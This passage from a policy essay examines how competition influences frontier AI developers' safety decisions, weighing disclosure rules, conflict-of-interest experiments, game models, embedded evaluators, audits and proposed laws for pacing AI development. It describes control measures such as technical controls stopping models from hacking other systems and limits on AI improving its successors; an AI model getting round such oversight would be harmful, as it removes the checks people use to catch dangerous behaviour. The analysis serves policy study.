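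David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, took the warnings more seriously. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance problem rather than an ordinary technology risk. His point holds even if the warnings aren't binding, because investors who have read them can't later claim they didn't know what they were funding.

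Anthropic's staff have spoken more bluntly outside the prospectus. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The prospectus also mentions existential risk, but attributes the worry to unnamed people: "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers".

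Mowshowitz noticed this passive wording, and argues in the thezvi post that Anthropic wanted investors to see a company with a grand mission that otherwise behaved as normally as possible. In his view, it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor might well prefer that picture, but a researcher deciding whether to join Anthropic might prefer the opposite, so the company has reason to emphasise different things to each.

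Anthropic's message on slowing down alone was more consistent. In its June report on AI that builds AI, Anthropic made a pause conditional on frontier competitors verifiably pausing too, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. Anthropic probably means what it says, because it gave the public and its investors much the same account.

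But in September, when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence, the company responded by pointing to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM describes as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description is accurate, but it omits that Anthropic's firm promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and only when Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors are careful. Someone who read only the response could easily think the policy would stop Anthropic in more situations than it does.

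Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", his term for AI that improves itself. If his reading is right, this disclosure is important because commercial pressure to continue would be strongest at about the point where Anthropic's promises to delay begin to apply. Those promises also depend on AI that can automate research.

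None of this rules out Anthropic slowing down alone for shorter periods. The prospectus itself mentions a postponed training run, and in November Anthropic announced a six-week delay.

OpenAI has not published a comparable document for investors. It plans to delay its public offering until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak. Until OpenAI files a prospectus, outsiders can't compare what the two companies tell investors about the competitive disadvantages of safety measures.

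### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under both. When OpenAI makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the process. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary both review material changes.

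OpenAI's account of these duties does not require a company to say whether competition was a reason for a change. A company could justify a higher danger threshold by citing new research, without mentioning that a rival's product made the change urgent. Even if the justification were true, readers would learn why the company thought the change was acceptable, but not whether it would have made the change without the rival's product.

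OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. A rival's conduct could be one of those conditions, but OpenAI does not commit to considering it. The list of conditions resembles the last field of the specimen disclosure, which listed what would make A restore its filter. In Europe, the public document is only a summary of OpenAI's full safety framework, so some of its reasoning may never reach the public.

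In its legal framework, OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a covered model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and it makes no exception for what rivals do. The legal framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, instead of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A relaxation that looked insignificant under the Preparedness Framework could therefore still be unacceptable under the legal one. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and its risk assessments may draw on "market analyses", so rivals could still influence the result even though the rule doesn't mention them.

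Both companies keep their competitor clauses in voluntary documents, separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses a separate compliance framework for SB 53 when the law's definitions differ from those in its own policy. A company that loosened its competitor clause might therefore not be legally required to publish a justification, unless the change also affected its compliance document.

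It is less clear whether New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315 requires a developer to name competition as a reason. OpenAI's framework gives little guidance, because it specifically names only California's and the EU's frontier AI rules. A general duty to justify changes would leave the same gap as in California unless the law also required the justification to cover competitors.

The table compares the main documents. The last row describes the legal duties as OpenAI applies them.

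| Document | When it is due | What the company must disclose | Who approves or reviews it | Must it name competition as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular Risk Report | Every three to six months | Catastrophic risks, safeguards and noteworthy changes | Chief executive and responsible officer | No |
| Extra items in Anthropic's Risk Report | When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument | Comparison with competitors, its role in the assessment, benefits and advocacy | Board and trust too, if the argument plays a major role | Only as part of the argument about risk |
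| OpenAI's acknowledgement | When OpenAI adjusts its requirements because of a less careful rival | That it is making an adjustment | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its safety group | In effect, yes |
| Share prospectus | Before a company first sells shares to the public | Risks that matter to investors | The company, without endorsement by the SEC | Only if it matters to investors |
| Compliance framework (SB 53 and EU Code) | Within 30 days of a material change | The change and a justification | Legal department and two board-level bodies | No such duty in OpenAI's account |

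A variation on the specimen disclosure shows how a decision could escape all of them. In this variation, the filter concerns nerve agents instead of overdoses, so it comes under the rules on catastrophic risk, and the customers are chemical companies. As before, the developer loosens the filter on 4 May to keep contracts worth $15 million a year, and installs a better one on 4 July.

If the developer followed Anthropic's policy, it would have to report the change if it was noteworthy, but the report might not appear until months after the better filter was introduced. It would not have to include the extra items on competitors, because it acted to keep customers and did not make a marginal-risk argument. If it followed OpenAI's policy, it would have to acknowledge the change only if it had adjusted its formal requirements because of the rival, and it might decide that the looser filter still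 met them. A change to a filter's settings might not alter the compliance framework, and the contracts would be too small to mention in a prospectus. The public could eventually learn that the filter had been weaker for two months but never learn that the developer had weakened it to keep customers from leaving for a rival.

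## The argument for disclosure, premise by premise

A rule that made developers say when competition had shaped a safety decision would fill the gap that these documents leave. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. Competition changes some safety decisions.
2. Outsiders can't currently tell which ones.
3. Regulators, customers, staff and rivals would act better if they could tell.
4. The benefit would be greater than the cost.

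The argument depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80% confident in each, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true.

### Competition changes some decisions

Much of the evidence here comes from the developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both take rivals' conduct into account. Altman announced earlier releases after DeepSeek's R1, and Kaplan cited competitors when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

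A sceptic can answer that a company tired of an expensive promise would rather blame its competitors than admit it wanted the money. Anthropic and OpenAI also each kept a stricter policy in 2026 after a rival had chosen a looser one, so competitive pressure may be weaker than the companies claim.

If the sceptic is right, some of the companies' explanations are false, which is a reason to ask for supporting evidence. A developer that filled in the specimen disclosure would have to show what its rival did and how many customers left, and those facts are harder to invent than a general complaint about competition. The premise also requires only that competition changes some decisions. The number matters more for how burdensome disclosure would be. If competition changed one decision in 50, a rule that covered every decision would produce 49 reports of no influence for each useful one.

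### Outsiders can't tell which ones

Economic theory offers a reason to think no disclosure rule is needed. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if companies can prove what they know about their products, nearly all will choose to disclose it, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this process unraveling.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have each shortened their safety tests by 9 weeks. A did so only because new software had made the tests faster. B cut 6 weeks for that reason and another 3 because a rival was about to launch. C cut all 9 because of the rival. Outsiders know that competition accounts for 0, 3 and 9 weeks of the cuts, but not which figure belongs to which developer. The more weeks a developer cut because of competition, the worse they think of it.

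Assume for now that each developer can prove its reasons. If all three stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average of 4 weeks for each, so A gains by proving that its figure is 0. Outsiders then know that the two silent developers have figures of 3 and 9, but not which has which, so they assume 6 for each. B now gains by proving that its figure is 3. Only C is left, so outsiders can work out that its figure is 9.

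Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind this result: that the company always has the information and the market knows it does, and that disclosure costs nothing. The company must also be able to prove its claim, which the developers in the example can't do. An auditor could confirm from the test logs that all three developers cut 9 weeks, but not how many weeks each would have cut without a rival. C can claim that faster software explains its whole cut, just as A truthfully does. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so they go on assuming 4 weeks for everyone, and A gets no credit for resisting the pressure.

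A developer may not know the answer either, since committee members can be wrong about their own reasons. It may also prefer not to find out. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) notes that some sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it later. Suppose again that reasons are provable, and that there are many developers like A, B and C, half of which never recorded what they would have done without a rival. Those like A and B still disclose if they have records. Of the developers that stay silent, three-quarters have no records and a quarter are like C. Outsiders should then assume 5.25 weeks for a silent developer (three-quarters of 4 plus a quarter of 9), so a developer like C gains by staying silent.

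CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes another exception, in which a company doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. Frontier developers have this problem because they speak to several audiences at once. An announcement that a company held back a finished model for four months might please recruits but worry investors.

People also draw the wrong conclusion from silence in much simpler settings. Jin and colleagues had 212 students at New York University play 45 rounds of a game in changing pairs. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, guessers should treat silence as a 1, so every sender with a higher number should report it.

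Senders reported a 4 or a 5 almost every time, a 3 about 89% of the time, and a 2 only 41% of the time. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.58, but guessers guessed 2.02 on average. A sender with a 2 therefore had almost nothing to gain by reporting it.

In another experiment, players learned the true number after every round, and disclosure became nearly complete. Jin and colleagues doubt that consumers often get such feedback. People outside AI companies get very little, because they seldom find out why a developer shortened a test. A summary of how often senders had reported and withheld each number also improved the guesses and led senders to disclose more. The average of the reported numbers did not help, because guessers couldn't work out from it what senders had withheld.

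Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to reveal good news and provable facts, such as the dates of tests, but not why developers cut tests short. Consistent with this, developers have announced pauses, but never that they shortened a test because of a rival.

Penalties for nondisclosure may not be enough to ensure disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or when buyers are more likely to catch the omission. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has disclosed nothing. The result may not apply to fines paid to a regulator, because they would not compensate buyers.

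### Who would act better, and how

Each audience would use the information differently. If a regulator learned that A would have kept its filter had B done the same, it would have a reason to consider one rule for both. It would have much less reason if A had loosened the filter because new evidence showed the filter was useless. Recruits could choose another employer. B could correct a false account of its own conduct, which would help if A had loosened its filter because of a rumour.

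Customers are the least promising audience. Most of them don't bear the harm, and a customer whose requests A blocks would learn from A's disclosure where to get them answered. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a client can leave an adviser who gives bad advice, and a stranger poisoned with an AI model's help doesn't have that option because they were never a customer.

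Research on conflicts of interest raises a more serious doubt, since disclosure has sometimes made biased advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of jars of coins. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title, the 147 participants were students, and each played either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers could examine each of six jars closely. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received an adviser's suggestion before they guessed.

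Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of the two groups with a conflict, the estimator saw a note in large type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser earned money. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
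|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest raised their suggestions by $4 when the conflict was disclosed to the estimator. Estimators became more wary, but the gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by only about $2.50, which was not statistically significant. Their average guess was almost exactly right because the inflated advice offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars, but individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that disclosure worsened the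 advice is stronger than the evidence that it cost the estimators money.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

Cain's dissertation also reports a house-price test with 261 participants, in which each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they didn't have to disclose it and $255,000 when they did.

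An AI developer could react in similar ways. Managers who have told the public about competitive pressure may feel freer to give in to it. They may also overstate the danger of losing customers if they expect readers to discount their estimate.

### Conflicts that people can refuse

The advisers in those experiments couldn't turn down the payment that gave them a conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether that mattered. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. Advisers who had no choice about their conflict overstated the number by 92 dots on average if they had to disclose the conflict and by 29 if they did not, so disclosure backfired again.

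In the next experiment, 101 advisers chose between a payment that rewarded an accurate guess and a larger one that rewarded a guess well above the truth. Without disclosure, 63% took the larger payment, which created a conflict of interest. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, 33% did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed within 10 dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who took the larger payment still inflated their advice, so the improvement came from those who turned it down.

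A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, compared voluntary and mandatory disclosure. With no disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was mandatory. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Voluntary disclosure worked partly because the researchers told the recipient whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

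A general statement that a frontier developer faces competition is similar to the disclosures that backfired, because the developer can't avoid having rivals. But the developer can usually choose how much a rival affects a particular decision. In the specimen disclosure, A could have loosened its filter only for verified hospitals. If Sah and Loewenstein's results carry over, much of the benefit of a duty to explain each decision would come before anyone read the explanation, because the committee would know that it had to justify rejecting the narrower option.

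The effect of disclosure also depends on the adviser's professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure made advice less biased when people thought the norm was to put clients first, and more biased when they thought it was to put themselves first. Most earlier studies had used ordinary participants playing advisers. In an interview with the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government, Sah said that practising physicians and financial advisers gave better advice when they had to disclose their conflicts. This is evidence that disclosure can change the conduct of people who have a real duty to others in their work, though it concerns individuals advising clients, not companies deciding how long to test a product.

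A summary of Sah's work by Cambridge Judge Business School warns that disclosure may increase bias where the pressure for profit is high. A frontier developer has some staff who work under that pressure and others guided by a duty to the public. Its safety staff may see a disclosure form as a reminder of that duty, while a sales team may treat it as permission to be biased, so the effect of disclosure could depend a good deal on which of them fills in the form.

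Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, dispute the encouraging results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the discloser is lying on purpose. In his dissertation, Cain argues that biased advice is more often unintentional. An executive who sincerely believed that two weeks of testing was enough would not be embarrassed to say so, so having to disclose it might not change the decision.

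This objection does more damage to a rule requiring developers to admit their motives than to one requiring them to report facts. The sincere executive can still report the original testing schedule, the date the company learned of the rival's launch, and the options it rejected. A regulator can then judge whether the company was biased, even if nobody inside it thinks so.

Readers may also judge a good decision too harshly. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 people and describe a "disclosure penalty" for advisers who give good advice but have to disclose a conflict. A developer that loosened a filter because it had blocked nurses might suffer the same penalty if it admitted that hospitals had threatened to leave. It could reduce the penalty by publishing the error rates that justified the change, but it would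 still have a reason to omit the threats.

In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that disclosure can make people trust advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, and that policy should resolve conflicts of interest instead of only revealing them. That pressure probably matters little to a regulator reading a report, who doesn't have to face the developer in person. But the recommendation to resolve conflicts applies to AI companies, which could give the final decision on a safeguard to people with no stake in revenue. Disclosure would then show whether those people had made the decision.

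Disclosure has the most experimental support when it describes choices the developer could have made differently and is written for readers who can act on it. The experiments give little reason to expect that a notice telling customers that competition exists would have any effect.

### What disclosure could cost

One drawback of disclosure is that rivals learn who is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows a rival is close takes fewer precautions. B would learn from the specimen disclosure that A needed two more months to finish its better filter, and rivals could infer from an account of a shortened test when a new model would be ready.

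Developers could wait to publish such details until they had lost their commercial value, but a long delay would weaken deterrence. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with h at 9, a developer that relaxes alone gains 9 a year until its rival finds out and follows, and then loses 4 a year. Those losses cancel the gain in a little over a year if the rival finds out after six months, but take four and a half years if it finds out after two years. It would be better to announce immediately that a restriction had changed, and publish the schedule and reasons months later. Rivals would then quickly learn how the developer was behaving, but not how close its next model was.

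Frequent announcements could also make relaxing restrictions look normal. GovAI had this concern about Anthropic's rewrite. As in the earlier example of competitor clauses, a published excuse can lower the penalty for following a rival. Suppose that developers review 40 restrictions in a year, keep 34 and relax 6 under competitive pressure. If they have to report only the relaxations, the public sees six excuses for relaxing restrictions and doesn't learn that developers kept the other 34.

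Reports on restrictions that developers kept despite pressure would correct the impression that restraint is rare. A regulator could publish the totals for each type of safeguard, much like the summary that helped the guessers in Jin and colleagues' experiment. But this would help only if restraint were common. If developers had relaxed 34 restrictions and kept 6, the careful ones would learn from accurate totals that they were in a small minority.

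Disclosures may also become stock phrases. Companies facing legal risk have good reason to use one catch-all sentence, such as "we considered the competitive environment". Cain's dissertation describes a small experiment that included a similarly vague warning. The researchers asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were warned that the source "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another". The warning had no significant effect, and answers still shifted towards the suggested numbers.

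Students who read more specific warnings, such as that the source wanted them to answer too high or that the number was random, were influenced just as much. Precise wording is therefore not enough, and a useful disclosure has to include information readers can reason with. A reader can judge the decision from "Customers worth $15 million a year might have left, and a narrower change would have kept $12 million of that," but not from "we faced strong competition." Required fields and random audits would make it harder for companies to give only the vague statement.

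If the law requires the disclosure, the form should also say so. Taha and Petrocelli, in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser disclosed both a conflict and the legal duty to reveal it. Without that second statement, people may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, and a developer could gain trust for a disclosure it was required to make.

Exposing trade secrets is the hardest harm to avoid, because the most informative details, such as customers' names, security weaknesses and the results of tests on a rival's model, are often the most sensitive. A developer could file the full version confidentially with a regulator and publish a summary that gave revenue in bands, such as $10 million to $50 million. The summary could mark each omission, as Anthropic's Risk Reports now must. But staff at other companies, journalists and researchers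 couldn't check the omitted details, so confidential filing depends heavily on a regulator able and willing to read the files.

Combining figures from only a few companies protects confidentiality less than it seems to. If three developers report a combined six shortened tests, one that shortened four can work out that the other two shortened two in total. An annual total would hide more than a monthly one but would arrive too late to affect most decisions.

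A rough calculation suggests that disclosure is worth its cost only when the possible harm is large. In the specimen, the looser filter raised the yearly chance of the model contributing to a fatal poisoning from 1% to 3%. Over two months, the added risk is about a third of a percentage point. If a duty to disclose led one developer in ten to avoid that risk, it would take about 3,000 such disclosures to prevent one poisoning. Assuming each takes $20,000 of staff time, they would cost about $60 million.

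With the same odds and a nerve agent that would kill 1,000 people, the cost would be $60,000 per life saved. These figures are invented, like the specimen, and they leave out the benefit of better laws and the damage from leaks. They still support requiring full disclosures only for safeguards against severe harm, and a brief notice or nothing for other safeguards. This would also avoid most of the 49 useless reports.

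### How the game changes the value of disclosure

Even if the design solves these problems, truthful news about a rival helps only if it changes what someone does. In the earlier assurance game, A keeps its restriction if it is more than 60% confident that B will keep its own. Suppose that A starts out 50% confident, so it would relax its restriction. An outside evaluator then checks B, and confirms the restriction 90% of the time if B has kept it and 20% of the time if B has dropped it. A confirmation should raise A's confidence to about 82%, so A will keep its restriction.

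Without a reliable check, B would announce that it had kept the restriction whether or not it had. A would learn nothing from the announcement and would relax its own restriction. With a reliable check, A would still relax if the evaluator didn't confirm B's restriction, since A's confidence that B had kept it would fall to about 11%, but A would be acting on better evidence than it had before.

A developer may refuse to disclose alone, since Anthropic has told investors that its openness drew extra scrutiny from regulators. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes a contract that could help, called an assurance contract, which takes effect only once every competitor has signed it. Each developer could safely sign a disclosure pledge on those terms because it would have no obligation until the others signed. However, any one company could block the pledge by refusing to sign,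 and a company that expected its disclosures to be embarrassing would have good reason to refuse.

In a prisoner's dilemma, news about B doesn't change A's choice, so disclosure can help only if someone outside the game responds by penalizing developers that relax their restrictions. With h at 9, regulators, recruits and customers would together have to impose a penalty of more than 9 for both developers to keep their restrictions. If a critical news story added a penalty of only 2, both would still relax. If h is between 13 and 18, good news about B can even lead A to relax, as the earlier example showed.

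In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that expect each other to race can keep racing even when they see each other's progress sooner. Openness also can't sustain restraint in the model when the danger to the firms is low, because both earn more by racing than they would if both held back. If outsiders bear most of the harm, disclosure has to reach people who can act on their behalf.

Nobody has measured which of these games frontier developers are playing, and the answer could differ between restrictions. A monitoring rule that protects a developer from its own model may fit an assurance game, while a ban on a profitable use may fit a prisoner's dilemma. Dated disclosures would provide some evidence. If developers usually kept a restriction after confirming that their rivals had kept theirs, and dropped it when rivals did, that would point to an assurance game. If they dropped it even after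 confirming that rivals had kept theirs, regulators would know that publishing more information would not be enough.

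## Who could check a disclosure, and what common rules would add

Disclosures can reveal how developers respond to one another only if they are accurate, and a developer that relaxed a safeguard to keep its customers has good reason to give another explanation. Several documents could support the specimen disclosure's claim that A would have kept its old filter until July if B had kept its own, though none could prove it. A product plan dated before B's change on 2 March, with a better filter due in July and no looser one before then, would show what A intended while B was still careful. Staff messages from March and April would show whether staff were worried about nurses or about hospitals that might leave. A sales forecast would show how much A expected to lose. Minutes of the committee's vote would probably reveal less about motives, because people choose their words carefully for minutes.

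Anyone checking the claim therefore needs papers from the product and sales teams as well as the safety team. Four kinds of people could do the checking:

| Who checks | What they could see | Main obstacle | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewers | Reports, and whatever else the company supplies | They may need permission to publish | They review parts of Anthropic's risk reports |
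| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and messages, and staff they can question | The company chooses them and limits their access | METR has six people at Anthropic |
| Licensed auditors | Whatever the law lets them demand, including minutes and forecasts | They need a law that gives them this power | Mostly a proposal |
| Staff who report concerns | Whatever they come across at work, including remarks nobody wrote down | They risk their jobs and may know only part of the story | Some have spoken to journalists |

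### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require some redactions. The top tier adds access much like an employee's. METR, the only evaluator in it, has six people with company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

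Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If Anthropic had made the decision in the specimen, METR might not be able to read the messages in which 14 hospitals named B's filter, because those messages could count as customer data. It also couldn't read the lawyers' advice on how to describe the decision. Sales forecasts aren't among the exceptions, but a colleague who works on alignment risk might never be sent any.

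Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, so readers could learn that the two disagreed.

METR's November report on Anthropic, which it began before the embedding arrangement, shows how much a redaction can hide. After seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time, so METR can evidently publish findings that embarrass its host. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which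 made the work harder for others to check. He said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A company could give much the same justification for withholding its reasons for shortening a test.

OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Reuters had reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would help uncover motives, because employees may not speak freely in front of a manager.

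Even full access may not make an evaluator independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the bank examiners Amodei cites as a precedent are in the banks because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that in the same office to apply for one eventually. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

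METR's November report is some evidence against complete capture. But a finding that Anthropic is moving fast would hurt the company less than a finding that it misled the public about why it weakened a safeguard, so the harder test is still to come. A regulator could reduce the risk of capture by charging every developer a levy and choosing the evaluators itself.

### Auditors, staff and the White House Accord

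An auditor with legal powers could demand documents, such as a sales forecast, that a reviewer invited by the developer can only request. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI has endorsed two California bills on outside assessment of AI. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create rules on the registration and independence of AI auditors. Both bills had passed the legislature by 9 September and were going to the governor. Lehane does not say that either bill would have auditors find out why a developer weakened a safeguard.

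The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also includes auditors, but it is voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, along with OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

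1. Technical controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies don't have to use the same auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December they agreed with officials to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim to hold the first board committee reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

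An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a control works as the company intended. If a developer deliberately loosens a filter to keep its customers, the looser filter works as intended and could pass the audit. The board committee is better placed to ask about competition, since directors can request the sales forecast and the safety team's objections at the same meeting. But the Accord doesn't require them to ask or to publish the answer.

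Employees often know about competitive pressure before anyone else, and in 2025 insiders alleged that it had shortened OpenAI's tests. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but a developer can give in to competitive pressure without creating such a danger or breaking the law. A tester also may not know what the sales team told the chief executive. Staff reports would be most useful to an auditor who could then ask for documents the employees hadn't seen.

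### What a common floor would add

A common floor is a legal minimum that every developer has to meet. A regulator can enforce one without knowing anyone's reasoning, by sending 1,000 dangerous requests to a filter and counting how many get through.

Suppose relaxing costs A and B only 3 each, so without a rule both relax. A law adds an expected penalty of P, which raises the total cost of relaxing to 3 + P. A developer that relaxes while its rival does not brings in an extra 18. Each developer therefore does best by keeping the restriction, whatever its rival does, only if P is above 15.

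The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors examine 10 of a developer's 40 safeguards each year, chosen at random, they have a one in four chance of catching any one violation. In a market where each developer earns 100 a year, the fine must then exceed 60 to deter a violation. If inspectors examine 30 of the 40, a fine above 20 is enough. Better access for evaluators can therefore deter violations as effectively as a much larger fine.

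As with partial liability, both developers still relax if the penalty P is below 10. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A power to block unsafe models would make enormous fines unnecessary, because developers couldn't profit from selling those models.

A floor also helps a developer that wants to be careful. Under an enforced rule, A keeps its restriction without losing 8 a year to B, and it doesn't have to trust B's promises. In the assurance game, the rule can reassure each developer where a disclosure might not.

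The drawback is that somebody has to choose the right level. If a law had required the filter that blocked the nurse's question, both companies would have needed the regulator's permission to correct the mistake. A floor also doesn't stop a race above it. If the minimum is 60 on a scale of protection from 0 to 100 and both developers are at 80, competition can still pull them down to 60. Disclosures would help the regulator see where the floor might be too low, because they would show where developers had repeatedly relaxed constraints under pressure.

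Some common rules would limit a developer's total risk and let the developer choose its own safeguards. The AI Futures Project scenario that Gan used for his starting numbers includes a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The forecasters thought this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though these figures are judgments about an imagined case.

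### Three proposals for common rules

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework capable of slowing AI development. According to Axios, they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. This is testimony from insiders at several rival companies, though it concerns the overall pace of development and not any particular safeguard. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition did not come entirely from staff.

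Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Its sequel of 30 November proposed five principles for a law. The table draws on the summaries in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The last column gives the likely effect on competition.

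| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before a company trains, internally uses or releases a new frontier model, and publication of serious incidents | No company saves time by skipping the assessment |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, with a power to block unacceptable models | An unsafe model can't win customers |
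| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent evaluators | Companies have better grounds to trust one another |
| Speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successor | Rivals lose similar amounts of time |
| Pacing | Safety and security standards that depend on a model's capability, with a power to block training or release | A careless company can't overtake by ignoring them |

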